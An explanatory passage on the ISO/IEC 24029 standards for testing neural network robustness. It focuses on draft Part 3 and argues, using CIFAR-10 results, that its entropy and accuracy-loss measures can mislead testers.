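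The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers tests of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of the methods (ISO, 2021), and Part 2 explains how to prove robustness mathematically (ISO, 2023). Part 3, on statistical tests, is the draft that requires tests of combined changes. Voting on it closed on April 28, 2026, and ISO still lists it as under development.

Under Part 3, a system can also be robust because it hands control to a person. In that case, testers may assess how well it detects the inputs that should trigger the handover. They must set their pass marks before testing and repeat the assessment with fresh data while the system is in use, more often if the risks are higher.

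Two of the draft's suggested measures could mislead. One is low entropy across a model's predictions, taken as a sign of robustness. Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones, so a fragile model could score better on this measure than a hardened one.

The other measure is the loss of accuracy when conditions change, and a smaller loss counts as more robust. In CIFAR-10 tests by Yin and colleagues, common corruptions lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.3% to 81.0%, a loss of 6.3 points, and an AutoAugment network's from 96.9% to 86.1%, a loss of 10.8 points. If the largest loss allowed were 8 points, the first network would pass and the second would fail, even though the second was more accurate before and after the corruption. Testers can avoid this by also setting a minimum accuracy under the changed conditions.
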